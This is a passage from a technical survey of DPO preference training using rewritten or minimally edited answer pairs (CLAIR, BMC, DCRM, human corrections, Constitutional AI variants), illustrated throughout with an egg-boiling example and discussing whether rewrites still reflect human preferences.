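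They also built two datasets from the same answers by Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. In one, a reward model chose the preferred answer in each pair. In the other, they always labelled Gemma's answer as preferred because Gemma is the stronger model. Llama 3.2 1B's length-controlled win rate rose from 14.2% to 20.0% with the reward model's labels and fell to 10.3% with the fixed labels. Training on the fixed labels passed on Gemma's habits, such as using more emojis. Some of the damage probably came from mislabelling, since the reward model had preferred Mistral's answer in about 30% of the pairs. With Llama 2 7B, the two sets of labels gave results less than one point apart.

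### Which words cancel in the loss

A small edit helps because much of the text in the two answers then cancels. Because the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, the margin is a sum over tokens, as Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, write it:

$$\beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w^t\mid x,y_w^{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w^t\mid x,y_w^{<t})}\;-\;\beta\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l^t\mid x,y_l^{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l^t\mid x,y_l^{<t})}$$

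Here $y^t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y^{<t}$ is everything before it. Suppose the rejected answer is "Boil the egg for three minutes, then peel it" and the preferred answer only replaces "three" with "nine to ten". The words "Boil the egg for" follow the same context in both answers, so the model gives them the same log-probabilities. Their contributions to the two sums therefore cancel exactly, in the loss and in its gradient, throughout training.

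The next word is "nine" in one answer and "three" in the other, still after the same context. A language model computes a score $z$ for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. The total is the same for both words, so it drops out of the difference:

$$\log\pi_\theta(\text{nine}\mid\cdot)-\log\pi_\theta(\text{three}\mid\cdot)=z_{\text{nine}}-z_{\text{three}}$$

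At this position, the loss directly raises the score of "nine" and lowers the score of "three", with no direct effect on the scores of other words. This is about as precise as a preference signal can be, although the other scores may still change because they depend on the same parameters.

The words "minutes, then peel it" appear in both answers but follow different text, so their log-probabilities and gradients can differ. The gradients cancel almost completely if the model continues in nearly the same way after either number. What remains is sometimes useful. For example, if both answers went on to promise a firm yolk, DPO would make that promise more likely after "nine to ten minutes", where it is true, and less likely after "three minutes", where it is false.

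The position of an edit therefore matters as well as its size. If the rewriter only adds a cold-water tip at the end of the answer, all the earlier text still cancels exactly. A cheerful opening changes the context of every later word, so nothing cancels exactly even if the rewriter copies the rest. Answers written separately by two people usually diverge within the first few words, and the later words rarely match.

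Cancelling shared text does not guarantee a useful pair, however. Jiang and colleagues tested a baseline in which the model continued the opening of the preferred answer, and its continuation became the rejected answer. The shared opening cancels exactly in these pairs, but the results were slightly worse than with ordinary DPO on question answering, mathematics and open-ended chat. The text that differs must still contain an improvement worth learning. Training on pairs of nearly identical answers also risks likelihood displacement.

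### CLAIR: revising the model's own answer

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR) to produce preference pairs with few irrelevant differences. Each pair consists of a model's own draft (rejected) and a stronger model's revision of it (preferred). The researchers instruct the reviser to act as a teacher, "minimally improve a student's answer", copy every part that needs no correction and not mention that the text is a revision. The reviser first reasons about what to improve and then writes the new version. The researchers discard revisions that break the required format or change the length too much. They found that large changes in length mostly occurred when the reviser had misunderstood the task.

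This produced about 29,000 pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used Jaccard similarity and edit distance to compare how similar the two answers in a pair were in CLAIR and in three other datasets built on the same prompts. Jaccard similarity is the percentage of tokens appearing in at least one answer that appear in both. Edit distance is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one answer into the other.

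| How the pair arises | Jaccard similarity | Edit distance (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIR: the model's answer and its revision | 43.11 | 1,108 |
| Two answers by the model, ranked by a judge | 39.06 | 1,258 |
| Two answers by other models, ranked by a judge | 18.05 | 1,203 |
| The model's answer and an unrevised answer by GPT-4 Turbo | 24.35 | 1,607 |

The answers by other models were shorter, which explains why their edit distance is fairly low despite the small overlap in words.

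CLAIR pairs are the most similar on both measures, but the revisions are not minimal. If two answers contain equally many distinct tokens, a Jaccard similarity of 43 means they share about 60% of them. The same calculation gives 56% for two independent samples from the model and 39% for the unrevised GPT-4 Turbo answers. The revisions also involve more than 1,100 character edits per pair, far more than correcting a cooking time would take. The prompt probably contributes, since it asks for answers that are clearer, more correct and "more engaging", and it is hard to make a text more engaging by changing a single word.

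A revised answer therefore differs from the original much less than an independent answer from the stronger model does, but only slightly less than a second sample from the model that wrote the original. If CLAIR pairs are better than pairs of that model's own samples, the reason is more likely the kind of differences they contain than the number.

Training on CLAIR pairs produced a better model than training on pairs with unrevised GPT-4 Turbo answers. But when D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked the implicit rewards of held-out pairs during training, the curves for the two datasets looked very similar. Their explanation is that with objectives like DPO, the model lowers the loss by learning any difference between the answers, whether or not it relates to quality. A developer who watches only the loss and the margins can't tell which differences the model is learning.

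### BMC: editing the rejected answer toward the preferred one

CLAIR doesn't use preference labels, so the reviser's knowledge and instructions determine what counts as an improvement. If GPT-4 Turbo, the reviser, were wrong about boiling times, the error would go into the preferred answer.

Jiang and colleagues' method, BMC (bridging and modeling correlations), starts from an existing dataset of labelled pairs. In the bridging phase, a language model receives the prompt and both answers and makes the smallest changes to the rejected answer that will improve it, using the preferred answer as a guide. The edited text then replaces the preferred answer in the pair, and the original rejected answer stays. In the egg example, the model would copy "nine to ten minutes" from the preferred answer into the rejected one, but could leave out the friendly tone and the bullet list.

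Unlike CLAIR, this keeps the direction of the original preference, because the edit moves the losing answer toward the one that beat it. It also keeps the content of the winning answer, which the editor can use to make corrections it might otherwise get wrong. But the label still doesn't explain why the preferred answer won, so the editor takes on DPO's credit-assignment problem and has to guess which of that answer's features to copy. A capable language model probably assigns credit better than a loss that treats all tokens alike, but it could still copy incidental features such as the bullets.

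In an ablation, the editor worked without the preferred answer as a guide. Average accuracy fell from 65.1% to 64.3% on question answering and from 49.6% to 49.2% on mathematics, while the length-controlled win rate on open-ended chat fell from 22.4% to 19.8%. The larger drop in chat makes sense because an editor can often spot a wrong sum without help, but there are many ways to improve a chat answer and the preferred answer narrows them down.

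These experiments did not test whether the same effect holds for fresh human choices. For question answering and mathematics, the preferred answers were reference solutions from the training data. For chat, they came from UltraFeedback's GPT-4-labelled pairs, although the editing prompt describes the guide as the answer that humans preferred.

Jiang and colleagues also tried the reverse, having the editor make the preferred answer worse with the rejected one as a guide. This also gives closely matched pairs, but the results were worse on all three kinds of task. They suspect that language models, trained to write good text, are bad at imitating the subtle errors of a weak answer. Similarity scores support this: the improved answers scored 0.88 for similarity in meaning to their guides, and the worsened answers scored 0.73.

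### Corrections by human annotators

People can make the small edits themselves. Yu and colleagues asked annotators to rewrite only the wrong segments of image descriptions by Muffin, a model that takes both images and text. The uncorrected description became the rejected answer. Models like Muffin often hallucinate, which here means describing things that the image doesn't show. A correction supplies the right answer, which even a clear ranking doesn't, and annotators struggle to rank two long descriptions when each has its own mistakes.

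The dataset covers only about 1,400 prompts. Answers average 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments. About 41% of the corrections concern objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. Each changed segment reflects a person's judgment that a particular claim was wrong, which is more specific than a preference between whole answers.

With 200 of these corrections, the model hallucinated about as often as one trained on roughly ten times as many ranked pairs from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. This is encouraging for small edits, but the feedback differed in source as well as form. Yu and colleagues had annotators correct answers from the same model they later trained, while the ranked pairs came from elsewhere.

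Yu and colleagues also changed the loss so that each corrected token counted five times as much as an unchanged one. They expected this to help because standard DPO weights all tokens equally. The evidence that it helps is weak. On their test of 146 image questions, human annotators found hallucinations in 74.7% of the original model's answers. Fine-tuning on an ordinary visual question-answering dataset reduced this to 65.1%, adding the corrections with plain DPO reduced it to 57.5%, and the extra weight reduced it to 55.5%, a difference of three answers. When an edit is small and most of the shared text cancels, plain DPO may already concentrate on the corrected words.

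BMC has a similar second phase, in which changed tokens count two to four times as much as unchanged ones, with the most weight on tokens to which the model gives a low probability. Jiang and colleagues had noticed that the model usually gives a low probability to the first token of a wrong passage and a much higher one to the tokens after it. For example, after a mistaken "three", "minutes" is a natural next word. Their weights therefore emphasize the first token, where the mistake is made.

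### DCRM: improvement relative to distance

If small edits work because they contain fewer irrelevant differences, the useful quantity is the amount of improvement per unit of change. Huang and Goyal turned this idea into a score for preference pairs, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

In the numerator, $r_\Delta$ is the preferred answer's reward-model score minus the rejected answer's. The logistic function $\sigma$ limits the effect of very large margins, and subtracting 0.5 makes the result zero when the two scores are equal. In the denominator, $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance in tokens, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the reference model gives to the two answers. The 1 prevents division by a number close to zero. The average margins in the study were about 0.01 to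 0.04. For such small values, $\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5$ is almost exactly $r_\Delta/4$, so in practice DCRM is proportional to the reward margin divided by the distance.

If correcting the egg time takes four token edits and changes the reference log-probability by 3, the denominator is 8. For a separately written answer with 60 token edits and a log-probability difference of 19, it is 80. If both preferred answers have the same reward margin over the rejected one, the small correction has ten times the DCRM. Adding bullets increases the distance, which would normally lower the score. But if the reward model scores bulleted answers higher, the numerator also grows, and DCRM counts part of the stylistic change as an improvement.

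Huang and Goyal trained models on many datasets and compared each dataset's average DCRM with the gain in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. The correlation was 0.59, so DCRM accounts for about a third of the variation in the gains. Its components correlated somewhat less strongly on their own, at 0.43 for the reward margin, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the difference in log-probability. Above a DCRM of about 0.075 (the raw value multiplied by 1,000), higher values were no longer associated with larger gains. The datasets with the highest DCRM also tended to contain the model's own answers, so part of the correlation may reflect the benefits of on-policy text.

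A selection experiment provides more direct evidence. From five sampled answers, Huang and Goyal chose the pair with the highest DCRM instead of pairing the best with the worst. This raised Llama 3.2 1B's win rate from 22.8% to 24.8% with its own answers, and from 19.4% to 21.7% with Mistral's. Llama 2 7B's win rate with its own answers stayed at 22.4%, probably because its samples were already very similar to each other.

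Choosing the closest pair without regard to reward gave Llama 2 a win rate of only 14.8%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. Jiang and colleagues found something similar when they sorted UltraFeedback into six equal parts by edit distance and trained a separate model on each. The part with the closest answers gave the lowest win rate, 7.7%, followed by the part with the most distant ones, at 7.9%. The highest, 10.5%, came from pairs in between. Replacing the preferred answers with BMC's edited ones raised the win rate in all six parts.

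Both results concern existing answers that happen to be similar. Such answers are often about equally good, so the model can learn little from the difference. When an editor corrects an error, the original and revised answers are similar but differ in quality. Selecting from existing answers rarely produces such a pair. The case for small revisions depends on this difference in quality, since a small change that improves nothing has no value as training data.

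### When the whole approach is wrong

A small edit can fix a local mistake but not a bad plan. If the rejected answer says to microwave an egg in its shell, where it may burst, changing the cooking time won't fix the advice. The rewriter has to replace the method, which leaves little of the old answer. CLAIR would drop the revision if its length changed too much. BMC's editor could copy the method from the preferred answer, but the new pair would be nearly the same as the original.

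Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, deal with this by training the choice of strategy separately from its execution. They prompted a model to solve each of 450 mathematics problems eight times, using a different strategy each time, such as working step by step or reasoning backwards. A small language model then scored every solution from 0 to 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence. The scores of the best and worst strategies for a problem differed by 0.295 on average, so the choice of strategy matters a great deal.

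The researchers sent solutions that scored below 0.4 back to the model that wrote them, with instructions to repair local mistakes and keep the strategy. They repeated this for up to five rounds and kept a repaired solution only if its score rose. Most of the pairs for training execution contrast a repaired solution with an original one that uses the same strategy. Unlike CLAIR, the method doesn't need a stronger model to do the rewriting. The threshold is odd because it excludes the solutions best suited to a small repair. The researchers say that a sound solution with a minor arithmetic slip scores about 0.5. Solutions with fundamental errors do reach the repair step, but the method discards them if the repair doesn't raise their score.

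Discarding them would leave the model with many examples of corrected slips and few of a bad approach losing to a good one. Mohsin and colleagues supply more of the second kind in an earlier stage of training, by pairing the best unrevised solution to each problem with the solutions that used the other seven strategies. The two solutions in each of these pairs differ in almost everything, so the credit-assignment problem returns. With only one solution per strategy, a poor strategy that the model by chance carried out well can also beat a good one that it carried out badly. The reported gains of up to 6.6 points on familiar kinds of mathematics problem come from both stages together.

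## The view that a rewritten answer no longer records a human preference

Mohsin and colleagues kept a repaired solution only if a scoring model rated it above the original. Other pipelines skip that comparison. CLAIR treats every revision as better than its draft, and Meta's ranking puts the edited answer above both answers that the annotator compared. Sceptics think that assuming the rewrite is better defeats the purpose of preference training.

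In the egg example, the dataset marks the rewritten answer as preferred to the three-minute one, but no rater has compared the two. The label is inferred from raters' preference for the original answer over the three-minute one. If the rewriter has misjudged what people want, DPO trains the model on the rewriter's taste, which the dataset has recorded as the raters' preference.

### What the old label implies about the new text

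Under the Bradley-Terry model, whether the original preference label still holds depends on how much the rewrite changes the answer's true reward. If 70% of raters prefer the original answer to the rejected one, the reward gap between them is $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. If the rewrite adds 0.5 of true reward, the gap grows to 1.35, and 79% of raters would prefer the rewrite to the rejected answer. If the rewrite loses 1.0, the gap becomes −0.15, and only 46% would prefer it. The label would then be wrong, because most raters would prefer the answer that training makes less likely.

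Only a bad rewrite would reverse this label. If a rewrite scores 1.0 below the original answer, just 27% of people would prefer it to the original. Labels from close comparisons are easier to reverse. If 55% of raters preferred the original to the rejected answer, the gap is only 0.20, and a rewrite that 45% of people prefer to the original is no better than the rejected answer. When the rejected answer is the draft itself, as in CLAIR, the label isn't based on a human comparison. The gap starts at zero, so the label is wrong whenever people like the revision less than the draft.

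Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, provide a way to estimate the cost of a wrong label. They study personalized writing, where developers usually have no record of which answer a user prefers and have to guess. They ask how much one DPO update changes the average quality $f$ of the model's answers to a prompt. At the start of training, the change is roughly

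$$\delta f \approx \frac{C\beta}{2}\,(q^+ - q^-)$$

where $q^+$ and $q^-$ are the true quality of the preferred and the rejected answer, and $C$ is the squared length of each answer's gradient. The approximation assumes that the two gradients have equal length and are nearly at right angles. A draft and its revision probably have similar gradients, but if the lengths are equal, similarity only makes the effect smaller and doesn't change its sign.

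Measured by true reward, the update is worth 0.85 units with the original pair, 1.35 with the good rewrite and −0.15 with the bad one. The bad rewrite therefore loses 1 unit, of which 0.85 is the lost benefit of the original pair and only 0.15 is direct harm from the reversed label. By this estimate, rewriting helps as long as it raises the average reward of the preferred answers, which here requires more than two good rewrites for every bad one. But the estimate covers only the first training step on one prompt, and a rewriter who makes the same mistake on thousands of prompts pushes the model in the same direction every time. Jin and colleagues warn that training on inferred preferences can improve the DPO loss while users find the text worse.

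Assuming the label also discards information about how strong the preference is. If people prefer one answer in 70% of many comparisons, the other 30% of the labels mark the other answer as preferred, and the average DPO loss is lowest at a margin of 0.85. If the pipeline always marks the revision as preferred, there are no opposing labels, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, even when the revision is only slightly better.

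### How rewriting moves the target

Pan and colleagues derived a formula for the model that minimizes the DPO loss, and it shows the effect on a whole dataset. The formula takes the ratio of each answer's frequency among the preferred answers to its frequency among the rejected ones, raises that ratio to the power $1/\beta$, and multiplies the answer's reference probability by the result.

Suppose the egg question has three possible answers. Answer A gives the right time in plain text, B gives the right time with a cheerful opening and bullets, and C gives three minutes. The rewriter turns half of the preferred A answers into B and changes nothing else.

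| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Frequency among rejected answers | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Frequency among preferred answers, before rewriting | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Target at $\beta = 1$, before rewriting | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Frequency among preferred answers, after rewriting | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Target at $\beta = 1$, after rewriting | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.04 |

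Training on the rewritten data ranks B above A, although no rater has changed their mind. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the optimum for the original data corresponds to people choosing A over B 67% of the time. After rewriting, that figure falls to 33%.

At $\beta = 0.1$, a more typical setting, almost all of the probability goes to A before rewriting and to B afterwards. B becomes the most likely answer once the rewriter changes about 27% of the A answers, compared with 44% at $\beta = 1$.

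Pan and colleagues point out that DPO in effect optimizes a reward defined by these frequencies, so it can produce a very different model from reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. Rewriting can cause such a difference, because a reward model trained on the original comparisons would still score A above B.

Revision violates the formula's assumption that answers are drawn independently, so the example indicates the direction of the shift but doesn't predict its size. The example also assumes that people prefer A to B. If they would have chosen the cheerful bulleted answer, the rewriter has improved the target.

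### Whether people prefer rewrites

Few studies have people judge directly whether a rewrite is better than the text it replaced. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) come fairly close in *HelpSteer3*. They collected written feedback on models' answers and had people edit the answers accordingly, which left 14,461 edited answers after cleaning. They then trained one model to write feedback and another to edit.

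To check the result, three annotators per prompt compared a 70-billion-parameter model's ordinary answer with the output of the full feedback-and-edit system. On 44 prompts with valid answers, they rated the system's output better 16 times, about the same 21 times and worse 7 times. Excluding ties, they preferred the system's output on 70% of prompts, but a split this uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The test also overstates the benefit of editing alone, because the system edited several drafts and another model selected the best result. Even with this selection, annotators rated about one output in six worse than the ordinary answer.

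Single edits had mixed results when scored by judge models. In the same study, one round of feedback and editing raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 57.6% to 62.8%, and the score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, from 85.0 to 87.0. An editing model trained without feedback did better on AlpacaEval 2, at 67.4%, but scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, no better than the unedited answers. Wang and colleagues conclude that hard questions need specific feedback. Testing such an editor only on easy prompts would overstate how well it works.

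*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much more favourable human results. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, not DPO, to train models to draft an answer, criticize it against written principles and revise it. They hired 162 people to validate the results, and the majority preferred the trained model's final answer in 85.3% of comparisons. In the pooled human results for one of the models, people preferred its answers 94.5% of the time to those of the untrained model with the same principles in its prompt, and 75.0% of the time to those of the untrained model when prompted to critique and revise.

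These comparisons measure how well answers follow given principles, which may differ from how much people like them. They also compare the outputs of different systems rather than a draft with its revision. The results show that a model can learn to revise in ways that people recognize as improvements, but a developer can't use them to determine how many assumed labels in a DPO dataset are correct.

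The judge model in this study chose the trained model's answers in 91.3% of comparisons, six percentage points more often than people did. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, though Bell and colleagues acknowledge a possible bias. On individual comparisons, the judge agreed with the human majority 73% to 79% of the time, while each human annotator agreed with the majority of the others 52% to 73% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

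A judge model can therefore replace a single rater reasonably well. It is a poorer substitute for many raters, because different people make different mistakes, while a judge repeats its own. If the judge favors polished text, collecting more of its judgments will not remove that bias.

### Asking people to compare again

The simplest safeguard is to show the rewrite to new raters and correct the label if needed. The only obstacle is the time this takes raters, and the Bradley-Terry numbers give a rough estimate of the benefit.

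Suppose two thirds of the rewrites add 0.5 of reward and one third lose 1.0, with the same original gap of 0.85. Three raters independently compare each rewrite with the rejected answer, and the developer drops the pair if the rewrite loses the vote. This check keeps 89% of the good rewrites and 44% of the bad ones, so the share of bad rewrites falls from 33% to about 20%. Raters often miss the bad rewrites because they are almost tied with the rejected answer, but for the same reason the resulting labels do little damage.

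Comparing the rewrite with the answer it replaced works better. A good rewrite then wins the vote 68% of the time and a bad one 18% of the time, so about 12% of the accepted rewrites are bad. When a rewrite loses, the developer can restore the original answer and keep a pair that people actually compared. However, the vote also rejects about a third of the good rewrites.

Re-labelling every pair may not be the best use of a budget, because the money for three more judgments per pair could pay for labels on new pairs instead. A spot check costs far less. If raters compare 200 randomly chosen rewrites with their originals, the developer can estimate, to within about seven percentage points, how often people prefer the rewrite. That is enough to reject a bad rewriter, but it doesn't show which of the remaining rewrites are bad.

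Developers usually have a model check the rewritten answers, as Dong and colleagues do, because it is cheaper than using people. In CuratorKIT, the same judge proposes a change and scores the result. If that judge overrates depth, it will propose adding depth and then score the result higher for having it. Having a different judge score the result would be a better check, and having people do it would be better still.

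### Letting the annotator edit

Another reply is that the person who makes the comparison can also write the better answer. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, annotators could edit the answer they had just chosen. The resulting label is better supported than a model's guess, since the editor had seen both originals and presumably considered the new text an improvement. An edit can also carry more information than a vote. An annotator who changes "nine minutes" to "nine to ten minutes" shows exactly what was missing. But the editor is one person judging their own work, and raters often disagree with each other.

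HelpSteer3 shows that an editor's opinion can easily replace the annotators'. Wang and colleagues had several annotators write feedback on each answer, then sent the feedback to a separate group of editors. In the early stages, editors often ignored it and made the changes they thought were needed. Wang and colleagues classed these as bad edits and later had tasks redone so that the edits followed the feedback.

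The bad edits, meaning those unfaithful to the feedback, shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while the good ones lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the editors' own opinions and partly to deleting text being less work than writing it. Readers might have liked some of the bad edits, but a dataset that marked them all as preferred would have recorded the editors' views and their wish to finish quickly as if they were the views of the people who judged the answers.

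Wang and colleagues also excluded from editing the answers that most annotators found perfectly helpful, because editing couldn't improve them, and those that most found unhelpful, because they needed rewriting from scratch. Letting annotators edit the remaining answers is a good reply to the objection if the editors work from the raters' reasons. The reply is weaker when an editor has only the label and must guess why the answer won.

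### Rewriting where correctness can be checked

Some rewrites don't need a rater. If the rejected answer gives a cooking time of three minutes and the rewrite gives nine to ten, the developer can check a cookbook to see which is correct. If the rewrite is correct, it is safe to assume it is the preferred answer, as long as the developer wants to teach correctness.

Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots*, apply this idea to step-by-step reasoning. They argue that all correct solutions to a problem pass through a few essential steps, which they call decision pivots. Their method samples several solutions from a model and keeps those that reach the known answer. If none does, the method gives the model the answer and has it try again. A rewriter then merges the successful solutions into one short solution, and the pipeline checks that the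 model still reaches the right answer when given this version. The short solution becomes the preferred answer, and each solution merged into it becomes a rejected answer.

The check confirms that the rewrite reaches the right answer, but all the rejected solutions reach it too, so the check can't show that the rewrite is better. Labeling the rewrite as preferred assumes that a short solution built around the shared steps is better than a longer one. Raters might well disagree if the longer solution explained more.

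Benchmarks offer a test of that assumption after training. Cho and colleagues report these accuracies for the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters:

| Training | LogiQA (logic) | MedQA (medicine) | MATH500 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 15.9% | 63.6% |
| DPO, strongest selection baseline | 49.4% | 25.3% | 68.6% |
| DPO, rewrites by the model itself | 48.9% | 25.0% | 68.1% |
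| DPO, rewrites by a specially trained rewriter | 50.4% | 28.6% | 69.2% |

When the model rewrote its own solutions, the results were slightly worse than with the selection baseline, GV-Gap. Rewriting outperformed the baseline only with a rewriter that Cho and colleagues had fine-tuned on the same task's training data, so some of the advantage may come from that extra training. Part of the gain on MedQA could also come from learning to answer in the expected form, since the untrained model scored below chance on its four- or five-option questions.

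Cho and colleagues tested the idea of shared steps on 500 questions for which people had marked the pivots. For 85% to 96% of the questions, depending on the model, at least one of ten sampled solutions mentioned the marked pivots. This does not show that every correct solution includes them. A solution can also miss an essential step, reach the right answer by luck and still pass the check.

Programs can check whether a response follows some instructions, as well as whether its answer is correct. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tested whether models resist program-verified corrections to their own drafts. The models accepted these corrections about as readily as a fresh model did. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so a moderate effect remains possible. When models rejected a verified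 correction to their own draft, 97% of their stated reasons alleged a flaw in the correction. A correction can satisfy a formatting rule and still have other faults, but a developer with a program that checks the rule needn't let the model overrule the program on whether the rule was met.

The objection about missing human comparisons is weak when the rewrite only fixes checkable errors, but it applies again when the rewrite changes anything the check doesn't cover. In the egg rewrite, an editor can check the cooking time against a cookbook, but no one checks the cheerful opening before it goes into the preferred answer.

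### Making written principles the target

The last reply is to accept the objection. The label records which answer better follows a set of written principles, and the developer never meant it to record what raters preferred.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known version in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They had a model answer harmful prompts, critique each answer against a principle and revise it, then used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on the revised answers. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of new answers using the principles, and its choices replaced human harmlessness labels in reinforcement learning. The researchers did not use the revised answers as the preferred side of a pair.

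In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 3 8B and used DPO for the second stage. The model revised its own answers to 10,000 training prompts, and Zhang fine-tuned it on the revisions. GPT-4o then chose between two sampled answers to each prompt, which gave about 5,000 pairs for DPO. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 6.05 to 5.46, with most of the loss in the second turn.

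The trained model also sometimes repeated polite closing sentences over and over. Zhang traced this to fine-tuning, where many revisions contained strings of repeated emojis. Cleaning the revisions first might have prevented it, and raters who compared them with the drafts would probably have noticed the emojis. The revisions were used only in fine-tuning, so the study shows the danger of unchecked revisions but doesn't test DPO on revised-over-original pairs.

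Later projects built such pairs. *Contextual Constitutional AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pairs initial and revised answers for DPO and credits the idea to Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs*, a guide to generating this kind of data with open models. The post describes the initial answers as preferred and the revised ones as rejected, which is presumably a slip of wording. The same mistake in a dataset would reverse every label, and there would be no human votes to check the labels against.

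*Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of pairs that rank a revised answer above the original. GPT-4.1 mini answered prompts with a list of principles in its context, rated its answer on each principle and revised it if any rating was too low. The researchers then trained the same model on this data and tested it without the principles in its prompt. GPT-4.1 rated how well the answers followed twelve principles on a scale of 1 to 5.

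| Training of GPT-4.1 mini | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.68 |
| DPO on 1,364 pairs, revised over original | 1.70 |
| SFT on 1,664 revised answers | 4.60 |

DPO produced almost no improvement, while imitation of the revised answers nearly closed the gap. The comparison was uneven because the DPO run used a learning-rate multiplier 20 times smaller and made fewer passes over the data. The choice of pairs probably also weakened the DPO result. The model wrote its drafts with the principles in the prompt, so the drafts already followed most of them. On a separate set of prompts, drafts of this kind averaged 4.55 and final answers 4.65. Features shared by the draft and the revision largely cancel in the DPO loss, and here the two shared most of the desired behaviour. Pairing the revisions with answers written without the principles would have been a better test.

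If the goal is to follow principles, people can still check the labels, and they may find this easier than judging overall preference. In the validation study for *Reflect*, people agreed with each other 80% to 85% of the time on whether an answer violated a principle, and the judge model agreed with them 81% to 89% of the time. Some of that agreement is easy to reach when most answers comply. Consistent with the labels, revision also reduced violations on average. It cut GPT-4.1 mini's violation rate from 7.7% to 3.5% on one set of prompts, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 47.3% to 13.3%.

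An answer can follow a principle without giving people what they want, however. One principle in the study asks for a historical parallel from a non-Western context. Bell and colleagues chose such principles because they would be hard for models to follow, but few people who ask how long to boil an egg would want a historical parallel in the answer. The fine-tuned models also did worse when the researchers put them back into the critique and revision process. Bell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to mention the principles by name without always following them.

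Developers can restore human input by asking people for the principles. For Reflect-Reasoning, Bell and colleagues drew on 157 principles that earlier projects had collected from people. *C3AI* (2025) describes a method for narrowing such lists, which reduced 58 principles to 15, and for testing whether a trained model follows the ones that remain. The labels then have a basis in human views, but those views are more general than a rater's choice between two particular answers. Under one of the collected principles, that responses should be friendly, the cheerful opening of the egg answer would count as an improvement, even if most people who wanted a cooking time would prefer to skip it.

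## Whether the model learns the improvement or the rewriter's style

A model can learn the wrong thing from rewritten answers even when the labels are right and people would almost always choose the rewrite over the rejected answer. Every rewriter has habits. If it edits all the preferred answers and none of the rejected ones, its habits distinguish the two groups across the whole dataset. DPO can lower the loss by learning any difference between them, so the model may end up writing like the rewriter without answering any better.

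### Corrections and traces in the egg pair

In the rewritten egg answer, the right cooking time and the cold-water tip are improvements, while the praise and the bullets are just the rewriter's style. DPO promotes all four. This is the credit-assignment problem again, and using one rewriter makes it worse because the same stylistic habits repeat across answers.

"Nine to ten minutes" is the right answer to one prompt. The next pair may correct a date and the one after that a line of code, so these updates have little in common. But if the rewriter praises every question, every pair pushes the model toward praising questions. Although the tip is useful here, a rewriter that adds one to every answer can teach the model to end with a tip even when no tip would be useful.

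*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* gives a formula for how well a trace predicts the label. Imagine a classifier that sees only whether each answer has some feature $f$. It picks the answer that has the feature, and guesses when both or neither do. If the feature occurs in a share $p_w$ of the preferred answers and a smaller share $p_l$ of the rejected ones, the classifier's accuracy is

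$$\text{Acc}_f=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(p_w-p_l).$$

Suppose the rewriter opens 90% of its answers with praise, and 10% of the drafts already did. Praise then predicts the preferred answer 90% of the time. If 40% of the drafts contain a factual error and the rewriter corrects them all, a perfect fact-checker would identify the preferred answer only 70% of the time. Praise is the better predictor, even though it has nothing to do with why anyone would prefer the answer.

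The published proof assumes that a model writes the two answers independently, which is false for a draft and its rewrite. The formula still holds, because the accuracy depends only on how much more often the feature appears only in the preferred answer than only in the rejected one, and that difference always equals $p_w-p_l$.

The model can learn the rewriter's style even when preferred and rejected answers differ little in style on average. For example, a rewriter might add bullets to recipes and remove them from letters, leaving bullets equally common in preferred and rejected answers overall. The model can still learn both habits, because the prompt indicates whether to write a recipe or a letter.

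Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, analyze a simplified model in which the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of its features $\phi$, apart from a normalizing term. In that model, the first DPO step changes the weights in proportion to

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)\big],$$

the average difference between preferred and rejected answers. With the numbers above, the push toward praise is 0.8 and the push toward correctness is 0.4. A trace with no average difference can also gain weight if it tends to accompany real improvements. Like the shallow bias described in *RLHF-V*, both effects persist however many pairs the developer collects in the same way.

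Traces of the rewriter's style can also slow the learning of corrections, because DPO gives a pair less weight as its margin grows. If praise and bullet points alone produce a margin of 2, a corrected cooking time in the same pair gets less than a quarter of its initial weight from then on.

### Safety training with answers from other models

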